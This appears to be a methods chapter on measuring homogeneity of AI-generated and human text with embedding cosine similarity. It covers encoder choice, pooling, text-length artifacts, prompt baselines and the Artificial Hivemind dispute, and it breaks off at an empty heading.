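BERT, RoBERTa and other masked-model encoders are trained to predict hidden words in a text from the words around them. To predict well, they need vectors that hold a lot of information about each word and its context. But the training doesn't require texts with similar meanings to have vectors that point in similar directions.

In *Sentence-BERT*, Reimers and Gurevych (2019) tested how well the cosines between sentence vectors match human ratings of similarity. They calculated the rank correlation between the two on seven collections of sentence pairs.

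| Encoder | Average correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| BERT, vector of a special first token | 0.29 |
| BERT, average of all token vectors | 0.55 |
| GloVe, average of all word vectors | 0.61 |
| Sentence-BERT | 0.75 |

GloVe is an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, whatever the context, and it still did better than BERT.

BERT's vectors contain useful information. When Reimers and Gurevych trained simple classifiers on them, for tasks such as telling positive reviews from negative ones, averaged BERT vectors gave 84.9% accuracy, compared with 81.5% for GloVe and 87.4% for Sentence-BERT. A classifier can learn to give the informative dimensions more weight, which cosine similarity cannot do.

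### Training on pairs of texts

Sentence-BERT is a version of BERT with further training on pairs of sentences. The original recipe has four steps:

1. Run both sentences through the same BERT model and average the token vectors of each, which gives the embeddings *u* and *v*.
2. Join *u*, *v* and the list of absolute differences |*u* − *v*| into one long list.
3. Have a classifier predict from this list whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither.
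4. Adjust BERT and the classifier to reduce the errors.

Reimers and Gurevych trained on about a million labeled pairs in less than 20 minutes. This training does not use the cosine. They attribute the cosine's improvement to the term |*u* − *v*|, which leads the training to move similar sentences closer together and dissimilar ones further apart. Without that term, the correlation with human ratings on one test set fell from 0.81 to 0.66. In a second version, they trained the model to make the cosine match human ratings.

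Many later encoders also use the cosine in training. The model card for mpnet, Hugging Face's *all-mpnet-base-v2*, describes training on more than a billion pairs, such as a question and its answer or a paper's title and its abstract. Given one half of a pair, the encoder has to use cosines to identify the other half among randomly chosen texts. Encoders trained this way, and Sentence-BERT models in general, are similarity-trained encoders.

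What the cosine measures depends on the pairs used to train the encoder. A high cosine from mpnet indicates that two texts would plausibly belong together, as a question and its answer do, even if they don't say the same thing. In training, the encoder can often find the right partner by recognizing the subject, because most randomly chosen texts are about something else. Stories written from one prompt already share a subject, so telling them apart probably depends on finer distinctions that training gave the encoder less practice with.

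Reimers and Gurevych found that an encoder may need specific training to measure a stricter kind of similarity. They used pairs of arguments about gun control, gay marriage and the death penalty, which counted as similar only if both made the same claim for the same reasons. The correlation with human judgments was 0.74 after training on all three topics, but 0.51 after training on two and testing on the third.

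### Layers and pooling

Each of BERT's twelve layers recalculates every token's vector using the other tokens in the text. Lee and colleagues chose the second-to-last layer because it was the default in their software and because upper layers reflect more of the context. When they switched to the third-to-last layer, no race gap changed by more than 0.02 standard deviations with either BERT or RoBERTa. Neighboring layers are likely to give similar results, so this check does not show what would happen with the first or last layer. Researchers using similarity-trained encoders seldom have to choose a layer, because the developers trained the final output.

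Pooling is the rule for combining token vectors into one vector. Mean pooling averages them. If text A has token vectors *a*₁, …, *a*ₛ and text B has *b*₁, …, *b*ₜ, the dot product of their averages is

(1 / *st*) Σ *a*ᵢ · *b*ⱼ, summing over every token *i* in A and every token *j* in B

Before scaling for length, the similarity of two texts is the average similarity across all pairs of tokens, one from each text. Every token has equal weight in this average, so a full stop counts as much as a word like "shipwreck".

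The main alternative to averaging is to use only the vector of a special token that BERT's tokenizer adds to the start of every text. This worked much worse than averaging in plain BERT, but after Sentence-BERT training the two methods were almost equal, at 0.80 for the first token and 0.81 for averaging. The safest choice is the pooling that the encoder's developers used in training, which is averaging for mpnet and the first token for BGE. Encoders built from models like GPT often use the last token, because these models process text from left to right and only the last token's vector can reflect the whole text.

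Changing the pooling partway through a study can create a false contrast. Liu and Shu describe this problem in Liu's earlier study of the same Reddit comments. The main analysis averaged DeBERTa vectors over up to 256 tokens and found that similarity rose among right-wing users. A separate analysis of long-standing users used only the vector of the special first token, with a limit of 128 tokens, and found no rise, so Liu concluded that newcomers had caused the overall change. When Liu and Shu used one corrected measure for both analyses, they found no rise in either.

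### Can cosines be arbitrary?

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) argue in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* that some kinds of training leave the cosines undetermined. They studied a simple linear model of the kind used to recommend films. It gives each user and each item a vector, and the dot product of the two predicts how much the user will like the item.

Suppose a user has the vector (2, 1) and two films have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1). The predictions are 2 + 1 = 3 and 2 − 1 = 1, and the cosine between the films is 0. Now multiply the first number in every film's vector by 3, and divide the first number in every user's vector by 3.

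| Rescaling | User | Film 1 | Film 2 | Predictions | Cosine between films |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 3 and 1 | 0 |
| First number | (2/3, 1) | (3, 1) | (3, −1) | 3 and 1 | 0.8 |
| Second number | (2, 1/3) | (1, 3) | (1, −3) | 3 and 1 | −0.8 |

The predictions stay the same, but the films can look unrelated, similar or opposed. In general, if the rows of *A* produce the user vectors and the rows of *B* are the item vectors, the predictions depend only on the product *AB*ᵀ. For any diagonal matrix *D* with no zeros on its diagonal,

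(*AD*)(*BD*⁻¹)ᵀ = *AB*ᵀ

If the training objective depends only on the product of the user and item vectors, rescaling the vectors' dimensions in a way that leaves the product unchanged does not affect the objective. Steck and colleagues show that in an extreme case, one such rescaling gives every pair of different items a cosine of 0. A second common objective penalizes large numbers in the user and item vectors separately. This fixes the scaling and makes the cosines unique, although they may still be poor measures of similarity.

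The proof covers linear models only. Steck and colleagues expect similar or worse problems in deep networks, but they did not test any.

Bouhsine's reply, *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (February 2026), accepts the mathematics but attributes the problem to the training. If every item vector must have length 1 during training, the rescaled vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1) are not allowed. Scaling the vectors to length 1 after training does not help, because cosine similarity already ignores length.

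Bouhsine's proof overlooks some special cases. If the two films above are the only items and their vectors have length 1, multiplying the first number in each vector by √1.5 and the second by √0.5 keeps both lengths at 1 but raises the cosine from 0 to 0.5. Adding a third film with the vector (1, 0) rules this out, because the same rescaling would change that vector's length. This gap in the proof should therefore rarely matter in a system with thousands of varied items.

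The reply clearly applies to mpnet. Its training objective is calculated from cosines, so a rescaling that changed the cosines between training texts would generally change the objective too. Bouhsine's claim that the same is true of Sentence Transformers, the software library for these encoders, is too broad. In the original Sentence-BERT recipe, multiplying a dimension of every embedding by 3 and dividing the matching classifier weights by 3 leaves the classifier's predictions unchanged. Steck and colleagues' argument therefore applies to that recipe, even though its cosines agree fairly well with human ratings.

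Sentence Transformers' *Pretrained Models* also lists encoders tuned for the dot product. Vector length mattered in training these encoders, but cosine similarity discards it. The library uses cosine by default, according to its documentation, so a researcher should check which function the encoder was tuned for.

BERT and RoBERTa are closer to the problem case. They are trained to predict words from their vectors using further weights, which can make up for many changes in the scale of individual dimensions. A dimension can therefore have large values without being important for meaning. This fits Timkey and van Schijndel's finding that one dimension accounted for most of BERT's average cosine.

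### When ranks work better than cosines

Comparing ranks is a possible remedy for oversized dimensions. The researcher ranks the numbers within each vector from smallest to largest and correlates the two lists of ranks, so an enormous value counts only as the highest rank. To calculate mean pairwise similarity, the researcher subtracts the average rank from each list, scales the list to length 1 and applies the usual formula for H.

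In the June 2026 comparison of 19 encoders, Parupudi tested cosine against 18 other measures on seven datasets. For the nine encoders with a dominant dimension, the best alternative raised the correlation with human labels by 0.055 on average, and the rank-based measure alone raised it by 0.053. For the other ten, the best alternative raised it by only 0.001. BERT and RoBERTa have a dominant dimension, while mpnet and MiniLM, another encoder from the founding study, do not.

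Training usually determines which group an encoder falls into, but E5-Mistral has a dominant dimension despite being trained on cosines, and a multilingual version of BERT has none despite being trained only to predict missing words. In both cases, the geometry predicted whether ranks would help. Researchers can therefore check the variance of each dimension instead of relying on a description of the training.

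Choosing a better encoder matters more than using ranks. Even with the gain of 0.055, the nine encoders with a dominant dimension remained far behind the other ten. Ai (2026), in *Beyond Cosine Similarity*, is more optimistic about measures based on order. The paper divides the dot product of two vectors by the largest value it could reach by reordering their numbers, and reports better agreement with human ratings than cosine across 11 embedding models. Parupudi did not test this measure, but found almost no room for improvement on encoders without a dominant dimension.

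### The same texts in seven encoder settings

Lee and colleagues encoded their ChatGPT texts in seven ways, using two layers each of BERT and RoBERTa and three encoders trained for similarity. The table gives the race gaps in standard deviations, measured against texts about White Americans.

| Encoder setting | African Americans | Asian Americans | Hispanic Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, second-to-last layer | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
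| BERT, third-to-last layer | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| RoBERTa, second-to-last layer | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| RoBERTa, third-to-last layer | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| mpnet | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| DistilRoBERTa | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| MiniLM | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.31 |

Texts about White Americans were the least alike in every setting. The order of the other three groups varied. Texts about Hispanic Americans were more alike than texts about Asian Americans with mpnet, but less alike in the other settings.

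The gap for African Americans is 0.40 to 0.45 times the spread within a text format with the masked-model encoders, and 0.54 to 0.69 times with the similarity-trained ones. This suggests that BERT's poor cosines did not create the race gaps, because if they had, better encoders would probably have shrunk them.

The gender gaps depend much more on the encoder. Positive numbers mean that texts about women were more alike than texts about men of the same group.

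| Encoder setting | African Americans | Asian Americans | Hispanic Americans | White Americans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, second-to-last layer | 0.010 | 0.013 | 0.12 | 0.000 |
| BERT, third-to-last layer | 0.014 | 0.031 | 0.13 | 0.021 |
| RoBERTa, second-to-last layer | 0.079 | 0.096 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| RoBERTa, third-to-last layer | 0.042 | 0.070 | 0.14 | 0.095 |
| mpnet | 0.077 | 0.005 | 0.28 | 0.004 |
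| DistilRoBERTa | 0.073 | −0.031 | 0.27 | −0.035 |
| MiniLM | 0.049 | −0.036 | 0.17 | −0.040 |

With RoBERTa, ChatGPT appears to portray White women as more alike than White men. With BERT's second-to-last layer there is no difference, and with MiniLM the result is reversed. Statistical tests do not resolve this disagreement. Even after the largest correction for pairs that share a text, RoBERTa's gap of 0.11 is about 5.3 standard errors above zero and MiniLM's gap of −0.040 is about 2.4 below it. The encoders evidently respond to different features of the same texts.

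The similarity-trained encoders have matched human ratings better, which favors the conclusion that there is little or no gender gap among White and Asian Americans. But the three encoders don't provide independent evidence, because they come from one project and share most of their training pairs.

### The census of 31 studies

Liu and Shu collected 31 studies that measure homogenization or diversity with embeddings, and rated each study's risk of the distortions they had found on Reddit, mainly those from text length. They rated ten at medium or higher risk.

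| Encoder | At risk, single-period studies | At risk, studies over time |
|---|---|---|
| Masked model or general language model | 3 of 4 | 1 of 1 |
| Encoder available through a company's API | 0 of 5 | 2 of 4 |
| Sentence encoder | 0 of 9 | 3 of 5 |
| Other or unclear | 1 of 1 | 0 of 2 |

The founding study, listed as a BERT-based study of group homogeneity, is one of the three in the first column of the top row. The ratings are Liu and Shu's judgments, and four rest on incomplete information. The ratings measure how exposed a study is to a problem, not whether its result is wrong. For example, the effect in Doshi and Hauser's story experiment persisted with DeBERTa, an encoder that Liu and Shu consider unsuitable.

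The rating of the founding study is reasonable for the main figures, which come from BERT, and for the gender gaps among White and Asian Americans. It is too severe for the race gaps, because all of them persisted in three Sentence-BERT checks that the census omits. One check used mpnet, the encoder least affected by text length in Liu and Shu's own tests.

The checks cannot rule out an error that all the encoders share. A good correlation with human ratings cannot rule one out either, because it concerns individual pairs. Each group's score averages a great many pairs, so encoding errors unrelated to the group tend to cancel out. Errors that raise scores for one group more than for another bias the comparison, and the standard rating tests do not measure them.

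### Encoders built from large language models

Several newer encoders start from a large language model instead of BERT. E5-Mistral and SFR-Embedding-Mistral, for instance, both take the seven-billion-parameter model Mistral-7B and train it further on pairs of texts. This further training matters more than size. In Parupudi's tests, switching from cosine to the best alternative gained 0.067 for the general model Qwen2.5-7B, but only 0.004 for SFR-Embedding-Mistral, which is equally large. A researcher who takes vectors directly from a chatbot's underlying model may therefore have much the same problem as with BERT.

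Some of these encoders, including E5-Mistral, also accept a task instruction, which is a sentence placed before the text to describe what the embedding is for. In principle, a researcher could use it to measure similarity of plot, or of how a character is portrayed, instead of similarity in general. This needs testing, for example on stories that share a plot but portray their characters differently. The instruction must be identical for every group. It is also one more setting that researchers could adjust after seeing the results.

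### Reporting several encoders

Lee and colleagues pre-registered a weak encoder, BERT, for their main analysis and added the six alternatives later. A better plan would first compare encoders on a small set of similar texts, using human ratings of how alike the texts are and keeping the group labels hidden. The researcher could then name the best one as the main encoder and specify its layer, pooling, similarity function and any instruction before calculating any group differences.

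The plan should also list the other encoders and commit the researcher to reporting all of them. The photograph study reported only results on which at least two encoders agreed. This rule guards against relying on one unusual encoder, but it hides disagreements that readers would want to know about. Counting agreements is also misleading when encoders share training data or when two of the "encoders" are neighboring layers of one model. Readers learn more when a study includes encoders with different training and reports every estimate in both raw cosine and standard deviations.

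To test whether the group gap really differs between two encoders, a researcher can resample the texts as described earlier, calculate the gap with both encoders on each resample, and record the difference. If the confidence interval for that difference excludes zero, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance in which texts the generator wrote, and the next step is to read the pairs of texts that the two encoders rank most differently.

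## Text length

With many encoders, long texts have higher cosine similarity to one another than short texts do, even when their content is no more alike. If a generator writes longer texts about one social group than about another, that difference in length can look like homogeneity bias.

### Why longer texts move together

Part of the explanation is averaging. As before, let *a* be the share of a vector's squared length that is common to the whole corpus, this time for single sentences. Averaging *k* sentences into one text leaves the common part as it was. The parts specific to each sentence point in different directions and partly cancel, so their squared length shrinks to (1 − *a*) / *k*. The cosine between two unrelated texts of *k* sentences each is then

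*a* / (*a* + (1 − *a*) / *k*)

If *a* is 0.5, the cosine is 0.5 for single sentences, 0.67 for texts of two sentences and 0.91 for texts of ten.

This assumes that each sentence is about something new. If a text just repeats one sentence, nothing cancels and the cosine stays at 0.5. In *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a version of BGE to embed ten-sentence texts made from scientific abstracts. They made each text by repeating one sentence, joining neighboring sentences, or joining random ones. Joining random sentences reduced the mean pairwise distance (1 − H) about three times as much as repetition did, and joining neighboring sentences had an effect in between. The researchers conclude that changes of subject within a text matter more than length itself.

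Their result implies that a story that packs several subjects into 30 words may lie closer to the corpus average than a story of the same length about one subject. A generator could therefore give a group a higher H by writing richer individual stories about it.

Repeating a text also raised similarity somewhat, which averaging cannot explain. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2023) studied this effect in *Length is a Curse and a Blessing for Document-level Semantics*, using a small encoder, MiniLM, that they had trained on pairs of short questions. The questions "what is NLP?" and "what is computer vision?" had a cosine of 0.06. Repeating each question 100 times raised the cosine to 0.42.

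Xiao and colleagues trace the rise in similarity to attention, the step in which an encoder recalculates each token's vector as a weighted average of all the tokens in the text. The special token at the start is not repeated with the words, so its share of the weight falls. Suppose it has 20% of the weight, the most important word has 30% and the other words share 50%. After many repetitions, the special token has almost none and the important word has 37.5%. All the words gain in the same proportion, so the change in one layer is modest, but Xiao and colleagues argue that it builds up across layers and pulls every token's vector towards the few words that dominate the text.

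*Length-Induced Embedding Collapse in Transformer-based Models* (2024) also attributes the effect to attention, which averages over tokens and so smooths out the differences between them. The smoothing is stronger in longer texts, so their embeddings end up in a narrow region.

Lengthening texts does not always raise their cosine similarity. When Xiao and colleagues repeated each text 100 times and embedded the results with MiniLM, without their extra training, the cosines generally fell. They also found that their trained encoder spread its embeddings widely only for texts about as long as those it had been trained on.

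### The same comments at different lengths

Liu and Shu measured the effect on ordinary writing. They took 20,000 Reddit comments of at least 150 words, cut each to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 or 150 words, and computed H for each length.

| Encoder | First 10 words | First 150 words |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.904 | 0.968 |
| BGE | 0.452 | 0.612 |

With mpnet, H stayed between 0.125 and 0.151 and did not rise or fall steadily.

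Raw cosine similarity increased more for BGE than for DeBERTa, so training a model for similarity does not guarantee protection against the effect of text length. But DeBERTa's mean pairwise distance fell by a larger proportion. It dropped by two thirds, from 0.096 to 0.032, while BGE's dropped by 29%.

Cutting a comment also removes some of what it says, so the test isolates length less strictly than repeating text does. But the writers and their opinions are the same at every length, so a measure of how uniform those opinions are should not depend so heavily on where the researcher cuts the text.

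Cosine similarity is also higher among comments whose original length was longer. With DeBERTa, the average for random pairs was 0.879 when both comments were under 15 words and 0.970 when both were over 120 words.

### The claim about conservative Reddit users

The comments come from Liu's earlier study, which covered 2019 to 2025 and two forums, r/AskConservatives and r/AskALiberal, where users can attach a political label to their names. Liu asked whether either side's comments had become more alike since ChatGPT's release at the end of November 2022. H rose 0.0081 above its earlier downward trend among right-wing users of r/AskConservatives and changed far less among left-wing users of r/AskALiberal. Liu concluded that only conservative writing had become more uniform.

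The conservative comments also got shorter, from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, and then stopped shrinking. With DeBERTa, shorter comments have lower cosines, so H fell until 2022 and then leveled off.

A series that levels off can look like a rise if the analysis compares it with a falling trend. Suppose H drops by 0.005 a year because comments are getting shorter, then stays constant. After two years at that level, H is 0.010 above where a straight trend line would put it. Liu's analysis would count that gap as new homogeneity, although the only change was that comments had stopped getting shorter.

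Liu and Shu tested this explanation with a length-only placebo, which keeps the length of every comment and discards everything else about it:

1. Take a random sample of up to 3,000 comments for each group and month, 915,225 in all, and sort them into narrow bins by word count.
2. Replace each comment with a random one from the same bin, whoever wrote it and whenever they wrote it.
3. Recompute H for every group and month.
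4. Repeat the original analysis on the new scores.
5. Do all this 50 times and average the results.

After the replacement, a "conservative" comment from 2023 may really be a liberal comment from 2019. The only remaining difference between groups or months is how long their comments are. The two political groups' scores differed by 0.0089 with the real comments and by 0.0072, or 81% as much, with the placebo comments. The monthly placebo scores for conservatives also had a correlation of 0.97 with the real ones.

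The placebo may reflect content as well as length, because many short comments may be jokes or one-line insults. To hold content fixed, Liu and Shu ran a simulation using a single pool of 8,000 comments of at least 200 words. For each group and month, they drew 1,000 comments from this pool and cut each one to a length drawn from that group's real lengths in that month. Every simulated group then had the same mix of topics and writers, apart from chance, but the simulation still produced a difference of 0.0069 with DeBERTa, which was 78% of the real difference. With BGE, the share was 96%. With mpnet, the simulated and real differences were almost equal, but both were small, at about 0.003.

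### Comparing comments of similar length

If length caused the difference, it should shrink when each comment is compared only with others of similar length. Liu and Shu divided the comments into five length bands, with limits at 15, 28, 47 and 86 words. They computed H within each band and weighted the five results equally, so a group's mix of short and long comments could no longer affect its score.

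The table gives the difference between the political groups in standard deviations of the monthly scores. The last row shows what remains after removing the variation that the placebo predicts.

| Measure | DeBERTa | BGE | mpnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original H | 3.96 | 2.63 | 0.67 |
| H within length bands | 1.09 | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| H after removing the placebo | 0.59 | −0.50 | −0.58 |

Only the original DeBERTa figure is statistically significant. When Liu and Shu repeated the length-band analysis with mpnet on all 6.06 million comments, the difference was 0.00.

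The DeBERTa result within bands is less conclusive by itself. Its *p*-value of 0.26 implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.8 to 3.0, so there could be a real effect smaller than the original one. The top band is also very wide, so length may still affect the result there. The case against the original claim depends on the agreement between the bands, the placebo and the simulation.

Liu withdrew the claim in a revised version of the study, *Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization on Reddit Was a Text-Length Artifact* (2026), but acknowledges that AI may have made writing more uniform elsewhere, or by too little for this design to detect.

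The original result held up under several statistical designs, including one that matched similar users and others that grouped the data into different time periods. All of them used the same cosine scores, so they could not reveal a fault in the scores.

### Longer answers on Stack Exchange

Liu and Shu analyzed 575,000 answers posted between January 2018 and March 2024 on eight sites in Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The answers became longer. On the two largest technical sites, DeBERTa's similarity scores jumped after November 2022, and a researcher could easily have reported the jump as AI making answers more alike.

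| | Super User | Unix & Linux |
|---|---|---|
| Average length before and after | 103 and 109 words | 95 and 110 words |
| Jump in H | 1.62 | 1.63 |
| Jump in the length-only placebo | 1.90 | 2.09 |
| Jump after removing the placebo | −0.32 | −0.05 |

The jumps are measured in standard deviations of each site's monthly scores. The placebo jumps were larger than the real ones, so the change in length was more than enough to produce the apparent effect. On Super User, the average increase was only six words. Monthly averages over many answers vary very little, so even a slight change in length produces a large jump on this scale.

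### Why the direction is hard to predict

The effect of text length on H can depend on both the encoder and the collection of texts. On Stack Exchange, H rose with length under DeBERTa, fell under mpnet up to about 40 words, and hardly changed under BGE. On Reddit, however, BGE's scores rose strongly with length.

The direction of the bias also depends on which group has the longer texts and, in a study over time, on how the lengths change. The false rise on Reddit came from comments that had stopped getting shorter, and the one on Stack Exchange came from answers that were getting longer.

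Researchers can find out how an encoder behaves by repeating the truncation test on texts from their own study, cutting a few thousand of the longer ones to several lengths within the range it covers. A result for 150-word Reddit comments is a poor guide to 30-word stories, particularly if the curve bends or changes direction, as mpnet's did on Stack Exchange.

### What length could do to the group comparisons

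In the founding study of homogeneity bias, Lee and colleagues asked ChatGPT for 30-word texts to control length. The texts averaged 26.61 words, with a standard deviation of 2.70. Neither the paper nor its supplement gives the average for each group, so readers cannot tell whether texts about African Americans, for example, were longer than texts about White Americans.

The truncation test gives a rough estimate of how much a difference in length between groups could matter. If DeBERTa's increase was the same for each doubling of length, it was about 0.016 per doubling. At around 27 words, a one-word difference between two groups would then change H by about 0.0009. The standard deviation of raw cosine in the founding study was roughly 0.03, so this change is about 0.03 standard deviations. BERT may be more or less sensitive to length than DeBERTa, but the estimate helps identify gaps between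 groups that are small enough for a length difference to explain.

The overall gap between women and men was 0.037 standard deviations, which a difference in text length of just over one word could explain. For the gaps of about 0.01 among African and Asian Americans, a difference of less than half a word would be enough.

Text length is much less likely to explain the race gaps. To produce the gap of 0.33 between African and White Americans, texts about one group would have to be about 50% longer than texts about the other, which the published standard deviation rules out. With four groups of equal size and an overall standard deviation of 2.70 words, no two group averages can be more than about 7.6 words apart, and they could be that far apart only if every text about a given group had the same length. Even if similarity in short texts were twice as sensitive to length as this estimate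 assumes, differences between the groups would have to account for more than half of all the variation in length to produce the gap.

The agreement between encoders also makes length an unlikely cause of the race gaps. If length affects BERT's scores as it does DeBERTa's, and affects mpnet's scores for short stories as it does for short Stack Exchange answers, longer texts about minorities would raise those groups' scores with BERT and lower them with mpnet. But all three race gaps were larger with mpnet.

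The gender gap among White Americans looks more like something a length difference might cause, since it was positive with RoBERTa and negative with MiniLM. Other features of the texts could cause the same change of sign. A table of average text lengths for the eight groups would be a quick first check.

### The risk with free-length texts

People rarely ask a chatbot for exactly 30 words, and Lee and colleagues expect homogeneity bias to be at least as strong in longer texts. Letting the model choose the length would make the test more realistic, but differences in length could then affect the measured similarity gaps between racial groups.

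If a generator's biographies averaged 120 words for one group and 100 for another, the same rough calculation implies that the difference would add about 0.004 to the first group's H with DeBERTa and about 0.011 with BGE. The BGE figure is about as large as the founding study's race gap in raw cosine. A length difference may be worth reporting as an inequality in its own right, for instance if a model writes shorter biographies of women, but it does not mean that the model portrays either group as more uniform.

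To rule out an effect of text length, the groups being compared must have the same distribution of lengths, not just the same average. If H rises quickly with length among short texts and slowly among long ones, a group that mixes very short and very long texts can score lower than a group of medium-length texts with the same average length.

Researchers often limit how much of a text the encoder reads, as Liu did. Neither the length nor the content of the text beyond that limit affects the score, so the longest texts are compared only by their openings.

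### Choosing a remedy

The easiest precaution is to request a fixed length when generating the texts, which reduces differences in length between groups. Language models follow such requests only approximately, so researchers still need to count the words in each group's texts. Token counts are better because the encoder processes tokens.

Truncating every text to the same number of tokens makes their lengths exactly equal, but it removes the endings and gives the openings more weight. If stories about one group share a stock opening, such as "In a world divided by prejudice", but differ after that, truncation would exaggerate how similar they are.

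Comparing texts within length bands keeps the texts whole. With 500 texts per prompt, five equal bands would hold about 100 texts each, which still gives about 4,950 pairs per band. The bands must have the same limits for every group, and each group needs enough texts in each band. If one group's texts are nearly all longer than another's, the groups have few texts of similar length to compare, and no statistical adjustment can properly make up for that.

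Regression uses all the pairs but requires assuming how similarity changes with length. Liu and Shu tried a crude version on Reddit data, adding each month's average word count to the analysis, and the political difference fell from 0.0089 to 0.0024. In a study of social groups, a regression could include the lengths of both texts in each pair. A straight line may fit badly, though. After Liu and Shu centered the DeBERTa embeddings, similarity was high for very short and very long comments and low in between.

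The length-only placebo can be run without assuming a particular curve or computing new embeddings. To use it on social groups, a researcher would pool the texts that one prompt produced for all the groups, replace each text with a random one of the same length, and recompute the gap. At each length, the replacements should come equally from every group. Otherwise, if most of the 35-word texts were about Hispanic women, the placebo would reflect the content of those texts as well as their length. No text should appear twice in the same set, because duplicates would inflate H.

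If the real gap were 0.010 and the average placebo gap 0.001, length would account for about a tenth of the real gap. The placebo estimates the effect of length and length bands correct for it, so the two work well together. For texts of about 30 words, the bands can be as narrow as two or three words.

It may also be possible to train an encoder to ignore length. Xiao and colleagues did this by training encoders to match a text with a repeated copy of itself, which made the encoders better at document search. They did not test whether this training makes comparisons of homogeneity fairer, so a study that used such an encoder would still need the truncation test.

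## Shared prompts and shared topics

Even texts of equal length can have a high cosine similarity because they answer the same prompt. If a hundred people write a metaphor about time, their answers will share a topic, most will be a sentence or two long, and many will contain the words "time is". These shared features raise the cosines even if no two people have the same idea. To interpret the mean pairwise cosine (H) of the answers, a researcher needs to know what H would be for a varied set of answers to that prompt.

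### What the prompt contributes

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested how much the similarity of answers depends on a prompt's wording. They had a language model write four paraphrases of each of 30 prompts, then collected 20 answers to every version from each of 42 generators. Answers to the same wording had an average cosine similarity of 0.821. The average was 0.781 when one answer was to the original wording and the other to a paraphrase. Answers to unrelated prompts scored 0.1 to 0.2. Paraphrasing a prompt therefore leaves most of the similarity intact.

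Changing the topic of the request can matter more. In the metaphors that Schaeffer and colleagues collected, the average cosine within a generator ranged from 0.741 for food to 0.854 for time. A study comparing one group's metaphors about food with another group's metaphors about time would find a large gap because of the topics alone.

Prompts that allow more answers get slightly lower similarity scores. Jiang and colleagues asked three people per prompt how many reasonable answers it had. Prompts for which at least one person chose "more than 20" had an average similarity of 0.800, compared with 0.837 for the rest.

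### The Artificial Hivemind dispute

Jiang and colleagues collected 100 open-ended prompts that people had sent to chatbots, such as a request for a social media page motto. More than 70 generators answered each prompt 50 times. Among the 25 generators in the main analysis, the average cosine similarity between one generator's answers to the same prompt exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between answers from two different generators, the average was 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Jiang and colleagues named this convergence the Artificial Hivemind and warned that it could make human thought more uniform.

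Their reference point was the similarity of answers to different prompts. In a critique from September 2026, Schaeffer and colleagues reproduced this baseline and found a median cosine of about 0.11, with 0.8 at the 99.95th percentile. A cosine of 0.8 looks extraordinary only in comparison with these pairs of answers to different prompts. One pair might consist of an advertisement for an invented religion and an explanation of what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen. Any writer who keeps to the subject would produce answers to the same prompt that are more alike than those two.

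Schaeffer and colleagues proposed a stricter reference point, the same-prompt floor, which is the similarity between answers to the same prompt that express different ideas. For example, one answer might compare time to a river and another to a thief. To estimate the floor, they grouped answers from 43 of the original generators by idea in two ways. For 50 prompts, they clustered the embeddings and compared answers from different clusters. For 15 prompts, the language model Claude Fable 5, which had written none of the answers, read 100 answers per prompt and assigned each one a core idea.

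| Pairs of answers | Median cosine | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | 0.11 | – | 0.05% |
| Same prompt, different clusters | 0.723 | 61% | 32% |
| Same prompt, different labeled ideas | 0.703 | 54% | 20% |
| Same prompt, same generator (Jiang and colleagues) | – | 81% | 61.2% |

The figures in the last row come from a test of min-p, a sampling method designed to increase variety. The shares were at least as high with ordinary sampling.

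More than half of the pairs with different ideas exceed 0.7, so that threshold cannot identify repeated ideas. Between a fifth and a third of them exceed even 0.8. No other fixed threshold would work for every prompt, because the floor ranged from 0.26 to 0.90 across the 50 prompts. Cosine does carry some information about ideas. For a typical prompt, a pair of answers that shares an idea has a higher cosine than a pair that doesn't about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

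Both estimates of the floor depend on what counts as a different idea. Splitting "time is a river" into fast rivers and slow rivers would count some very similar pairs as different ideas and raise the floor. The clustering estimate is also partly circular, because the clusters come from the same embeddings as the cosines. The label-based estimate doesn't have this problem, and its median differs from the clustering median by only 0.02.

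### What survives the stricter comparison

Pairs of answers to the same prompt have a cosine similarity above 0.8 1.9 times as often as pairs from different clusters, and 3.1 times as often as pairs with different labels. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the convergence is real but smaller than the original comparison made it appear.

The size of these ratios is uncertain. The 61.2% is for answers from a single generator, while the different-idea pairs come from 43 generators, so a generator's habitual phrasing may explain part of the difference. The two figures may also count different things. Jiang and colleagues describe the 61.2% as a share of response pairs, but it comes from a chart that seems to show prompts by their average similarity, as their main chart does. The share of prompts with an average above a threshold can be very different from the share of individual pairs above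 it.

The floor also leaves out every pair of answers that share an idea. Any real set of answers contains some of these pairs, even if a hundred different people wrote it. A score above the floor shows that ideas recur, but not that they recur more often than they would among human writers.

Jiang and colleagues also described the metaphors about time as forming two clusters, one about rivers and a smaller one about weaving. When Claude Fable 5 labeled 2,150 answers from the original generators, 90.2% used the river and 3.3% used weaving. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore reject the description but accept that the answers are concentrated. Answers with one dominant metaphor and some rare ones are arguably more repetitive than answers in two clusters would be.

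Jiang and colleagues also argued that developers would need to change how they train models, because min-p had left most of the similarity in place. Schaeffer and colleagues instead tried rewording the prompt, for example by telling the generator that it was a poet known for startling imagery. All five rewordings made the embeddings more varied in most comparisons. With the poet prompt, the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which was not a significant change. Embeddings can evidently become much more varied without a matching increase in the number of ideas.

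In the October 2026 revision of their paper, Jiang and colleagues added to the main chart's caption that random pairs are not "a matched baseline for same-prompt convergence", and they weakened their claims about two clusters and about training. They thereby concede the central objection to using random pairs as the reference point, but this does not affect the similarity scores themselves. Schaeffer and colleagues found nearly the same similarity with newer generators, averaging 0.805 within a generator.

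### The human baseline

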